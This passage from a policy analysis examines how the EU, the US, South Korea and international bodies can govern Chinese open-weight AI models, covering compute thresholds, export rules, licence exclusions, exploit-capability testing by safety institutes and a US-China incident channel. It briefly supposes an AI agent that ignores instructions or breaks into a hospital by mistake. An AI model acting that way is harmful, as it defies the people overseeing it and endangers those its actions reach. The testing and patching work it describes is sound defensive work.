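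This worked because Anthropic is an American company and the models ran on servers it controlled. Nobody could do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The order was also an export control, which stops American technology from reaching foreigners, whereas Chinese weights come into the United States from abroad. To keep them out, Washington would have to restrict the Americans who download, host or use them, a much bigger step that needs a different legal basis.

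The best-known American measure against one of these developers has the same limit. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List, the trade blacklist that Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* mentions. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American technology, such as advanced chips. The listing may slow work on Z.ai's next model, but it doesn't bar Americans from downloading the current one.

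Government bodies can control what their own staff use. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. Such bans protect official data from a service run in China but leave private companies free to run DeepSeek's weights. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill that would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. It would cover downloading model weights but would be very hard to enforce against a file that thousands of people already have.

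State laws come closest to the European approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. Publishing weights counts as a release. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on the largest developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

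### One model against three thresholds

By October 2026, the Chinese models trained with the most compute had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with that much compute and publishes it under an MIT licence.

| Rule | Threshold | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Twice the threshold | Presumed systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and loses the exemption |
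| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A fifth of the threshold | No duties |
| Chinese draft, computing test | At least 10^26 operations | A fifth of the threshold | No licence needed on this ground |
| Chinese draft, other tests | 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten place | Depends on the model | Licence needed if it meets either |

The same model therefore counts as a systemic risk under EU rules but falls outside California's. Under China's draft, whether it needs an export licence would depend on its parameter count and ranking, not on computing power. It would need a licence with 2.8 trillion parameters, but not with 750 billion and no top-ten ranking.

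Outsiders can only estimate the number of operations. The EU lets providers report their own figure with an error of up to 30%, and at 2 × 10^25 operations, an error that large would still leave the model above the threshold. An outside estimate could be off by more. M4 would exceed the threshold if MiniMax trained it on more than about 25 trillion word fragments, which is plausible for a model of its kind. Only MiniMax knows the number, but the Commission can ask for it.

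The company's best option is to argue that its model is not among the world's most advanced. CAISI's estimates, which put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind American models in hacking, would help a company in Z.ai's position. But a developer that tells customers it rivals Anthropic and OpenAI would have to persuade the Commission despite its own advertising.

### When the developer does not answer

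If the company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

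The effect of an EU fine depends on the company's other business. Alibaba sells goods to millions of Europeans through AliExpress, so it would find it hard to avoid paying. A startup that sells API access to European customers could lose those sales. A startup that only gives away weights has almost nothing in Europe to seize, although an unpaid fine could still deter investors and large clients.

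Hugging Face is easier to find than the developer, but the guidelines don't make it the provider, so the Commission can't simply use Article 93 to order it to take the file down. The Commission could still ask, and Hugging Face might well agree. Other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, may give the authorities more power. The Commission used that act in January 2026 to investigate X over its Grok chatbot, but no one has tested whether weights published in breach of the AI Act count as illegal content under it. Even if Hugging Face removed the file, copies would remain on other sites, including Chinese ones.

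Cloud hosts are the most practical point of control, particularly for the largest models, because a host can switch a model off in minutes. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't normally apply to a host, because the developer has already placed the model on the market. In the United States, the government could pressure American hosts much as it pressured Anthropic in June. That would cut many businesses off from Chinese models, but hackers who rent or own hardware could keep using them.

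Regulators can reach the firm that deploys the model because it has an address, customers and a business to lose. Since August 2026, a European company whose chatbot runs on Chinese weights has had to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. Rules for high-risk uses, such as some decisions about people's jobs or credit, will follow in December 2027. The Act can also apply to a firm's office in Shanghai if people in the EU use the output of its AI system there, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services*. These duties cover the product, so the firm doesn't have to test whether the model inside it can build exploits.

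The AI Office also can't do much about a developer that doesn't respond. A firm that builds on the model can complain to the Office that it never received the documentation it needs, but acting on the complaint means dealing with the same company in China. European firms would have more duties if the developer had openly excluded the EU than they do when it publishes for everyone and then doesn't answer. If the EU were excluded, a firm that built the model into a product would become the model's provider. It would owe a summary of training data it has never seen and, for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a full assessment of systemic risk. Few firms could manage that, so they would probably choose another model.

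## What other countries and international agreements can do

A receiving country is one where people use a model that no firm under the country's jurisdiction built or hosts. Its government can't withhold the weights, set conditions for their release or order a host to switch the model off. A country can be in this position for one model but not another. South Korea, for example, funds its own models but is a receiving country for Alibaba's Qwen.

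Such a government still has four kinds of policy tools. Public testing shows what a model can do. Procurement limits control what the state buys. Duties on deployers, the firms that build a model into a service, govern how people use the model. Faster patching strengthens defence and is the only one of the four that helps against an attacker abroad who ignores the country's laws.

### Testing and patching

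Anyone may test a model whose weights are public, and the AI safety institutes of Britain and Japan both tested such models from China in 2026. The computing is cheap. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours. Testing also requires skilled staff, who are harder to find, to catch errors like the faulty settings spotted in the institute's first run.

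A country without such staff can use the published results, because everyone downloads the same weights. For example, a model's score on a hacking test run in Tokyo is just as informative in Nairobi. But some tests depend on the language, so someone still has to check how a model answers in Swahili.

The Japanese institute also proposed AI-MEVIS, a way to use its results in patching. Security teams already rank flaws by technical severity, whether attackers are known to exploit them and how likely they are to be exploited soon. These rankings don't show what a particular AI model can do with a flaw. Under AI-MEVIS, when a model succeeds at a new exploit task, defenders first use its code and logs to identify the weakness it actually exploited. Each organisation then checks whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether it has installed the patch.

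If a freely available model learned to exploit the false-length flaw in the image library, a ministry that lets the public upload photographs would repair its copy at once. An archive with no internet connection could wait. The institute has not tested whether its method leads to better priorities. It also warns against postponing a repair merely because a model failed the test.

### What governments buy

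In October 2026, a South Korean lawmaker pointed out that the government's shared AI platform for civil servants included a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon acknowledged this and promised to replace the model with one from the national project that funds Korean developers, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*. The article reports no security fault in the Chinese model, so the objection seems to have been to its origin.

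A government can only exclude models it knows about. Of 1,845 new language models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August, 49.3% were built on Chinese ones, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. Yet none of the 102 small and medium-sized Korean companies surveyed in the same study reported using a Chinese AI service. The two figures describe different groups, and a company may not think of a Korean product built on Qwen as Chinese. Kim Hyun-joo of KOSA, a Korean AI and software industry association, suggests that contracts for AI products should name the underlying model and its licence. This would cost little and also help a buyer find out whether a newly discovered weakness affects its products.

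### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and medical advice must tell the people affected and take responsibility for safety, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). AI-generated content must carry a watermark. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it can apply to Chinese developers.

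The South Korean law's duties to assess and reduce a model's risks apply only to the largest systems. The criteria include using more than 10^26 operations in training, according to the US International Trade Administration. In January, the Korean government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The largest Chinese models were still well below the computing threshold in October. In March, the science ministry listed possible amendments, including one that would base the criteria on actual risk instead of computing power, according to ZDNet Korea. If "actual risk" came to include hacking ability, the duties could apply to a model like GLM-5.3 for the first time.

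Large foreign companies must also appoint a domestic representative. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists four triggers, any one of which is enough:

- Total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year.
- Revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- An average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year.
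- An earlier fine under a specified part of the Act.

The representative submits safety results to the ministry, asks it whether a system counts as sensitive, and helps keep the required documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, the company is liable. Seoul Shinmun reported that Korean industry worried, before the Act took effect, that the representative would be little more than a point of contact for the foreign headquarters. That worry seems justified for a developer that only publishes weights. Tencent easily passes the revenue test, but its representative would have little to submit while none of Tencent's models reaches the computing threshold.

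By 7 August, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had completed the procedure, according to ZDNet Korea. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished. The fine for failing to appoint anyone is 20 million won (about $13,500), which is very little for a large company. The government planned to impose no fines during the Act's first year.

The duties on deployers are easier to enforce because these firms are in Korea. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the decree spares a deployer from taking separate measures if the original developer has met its obligations. A Korean bank that assesses loans with a Chinese model probably can't rely on this unless the developer has met those obligations and can prove it. A firm that fine-tunes a model may become its developer under the Act, a patent attorney warned at a seminar that ZDNet Korea covered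 in February.

Korean authorities do not appear to have enforced the Act against a Chinese open-weight model by early December. Korea's clearest official measure against a Chinese model is the decision to replace the one on the government platform, and that decision did not require an AI law.

Some other countries may have even fewer rules to enforce. In March 2026, the Gulf states had no comprehensive AI laws, according to ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] "알자지라도 주목"…AI 기본법 시행한 韓, 규제·혁신 균형 시험대* (2026). Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority was considering a classification of high-risk systems. The United Arab Emirates was drafting legislation and expanding its sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision.

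### When the developer excludes the country

A country that regulates foreign open-weight models may lose access to them instead of gaining control over them. On 5 November, Baidu published Ernie 5.5 Flash Base under a licence that excludes South Korea, the EU and the United Kingdom. 김 reports that the exclusion also covers models derived from Ernie and the content Ernie generates. MiniMax excluded the same places and the United States from the licence for an image model, H3-Image, citing national AI rules, copyright, content safety and its lack of control over altered copies.

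AI law can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has no comparable federal law. The companies are also inconsistent. Tencent excluded South Korea from a preview of Hy3 in April, then released the final version to everyone in July. Baidu released another Ernie 5.5 model without regional limits later in November. Kim Hyun-joo considers this unpredictability the main problem, because a single clause can undermine a service that a Korean company has already built.

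### What Washington and Beijing agreed

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They established the dialogue at their Washington summit in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both statements commit the two countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

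Neither statement defines an incident, names who will answer a call or requires anyone to report anything. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments need to require companies to report serious incidents before the channel can work. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In early December, China still had no mandatory reporting of this kind.

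The channel works best for accidents whose operator is known. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital by mistake, Beijing could find out what happened from the company and explain it. If the agent ran on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro in a third country, Moonshot would not see the incident, so Beijing would have nothing to report. The channel is even less suited to deliberate attacks, because a government has little reason to report its own hackers.

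Mistrust also limits what the United States and China will share. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on those models' output, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless.

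Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange could matter for open weights, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records only Xi's general call to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

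### A new organisation and an older network

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Russia and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Arab48. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The published accounts mention no duty to test models, report incidents or give notice of a release.

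China has made more specific offers of its own. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi announced 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries. According to ITHome, the commerce ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology or writing rules together. Members gain little from the promise for open-weight models, because the draft export rules would leave published weights free for everyone. But it could help a member get a private copy of a closed model or train its own.

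The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, connects government testing bodies. Its founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Members agreed to cooperate on research and testing methods, but they are not required to act on the results. The network can help a small institute avoid mistakes like the one in Japan's first run, but it has no authority over what Chinese companies publish.

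### Independence or exposure

Chinese officials present open models as a way for poorer countries to avoid depending on a few American companies. The best evidence for their argument is the American order in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, since such an order can't cut off access to weights that users have already downloaded. Ha Jung-woo, who leads South Korea's AI strategy council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

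Price matters too. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 used more text than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of an exploit, but its estimated cost was $3.70, about half the $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

This independence covers only the models a country already has. Bae warned in July that Chinese companies could close their models once openness had served its purpose, and Alibaba has since kept its flagship closed. Countries also need chips to run the models, and a new American rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is aimed at Chinese firms that use data centres abroad, but it also gives American officials a say over the hardware a Brazilian company would use to run Kimi. Chinese chips are an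 alternative, though they would increase a country's dependence on China.

Receiving countries have some ability to test the risks they take on, since the Japanese run cost less than $700 and other countries can read the results. But the opposing position, that they can neither test nor refuse these risks, is partly right. Few poor countries have staff who could check a developer's claims or notice a faulty test, and even South Korea had persuaded only one foreign company to complete its registration by August.

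A country can keep an agent that ignores instructions out of its hospitals and ministries, but it can't stop someone abroad from using the same model to attack them. A procurement ban would not have protected any of the countries that Vapor Panda attacked with DeepSeek's model. A government that rejects a Chinese model altogether therefore remains exposed to attackers and gives up a tool that its own defenders could use. For most receiving countries, it is probably better to let defenders use these models but keep the models out of sensitive decisions until someone has tested them for that purpose.

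That still leaves these countries with no say in the release itself. At the launch of WAICO, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). As a modest start, China's commerce ministry could give other governments advance notice by passing on what it learns from developers under the draft export rules, so that they have time to patch. It has not offered to do so, even to WAICO's members.
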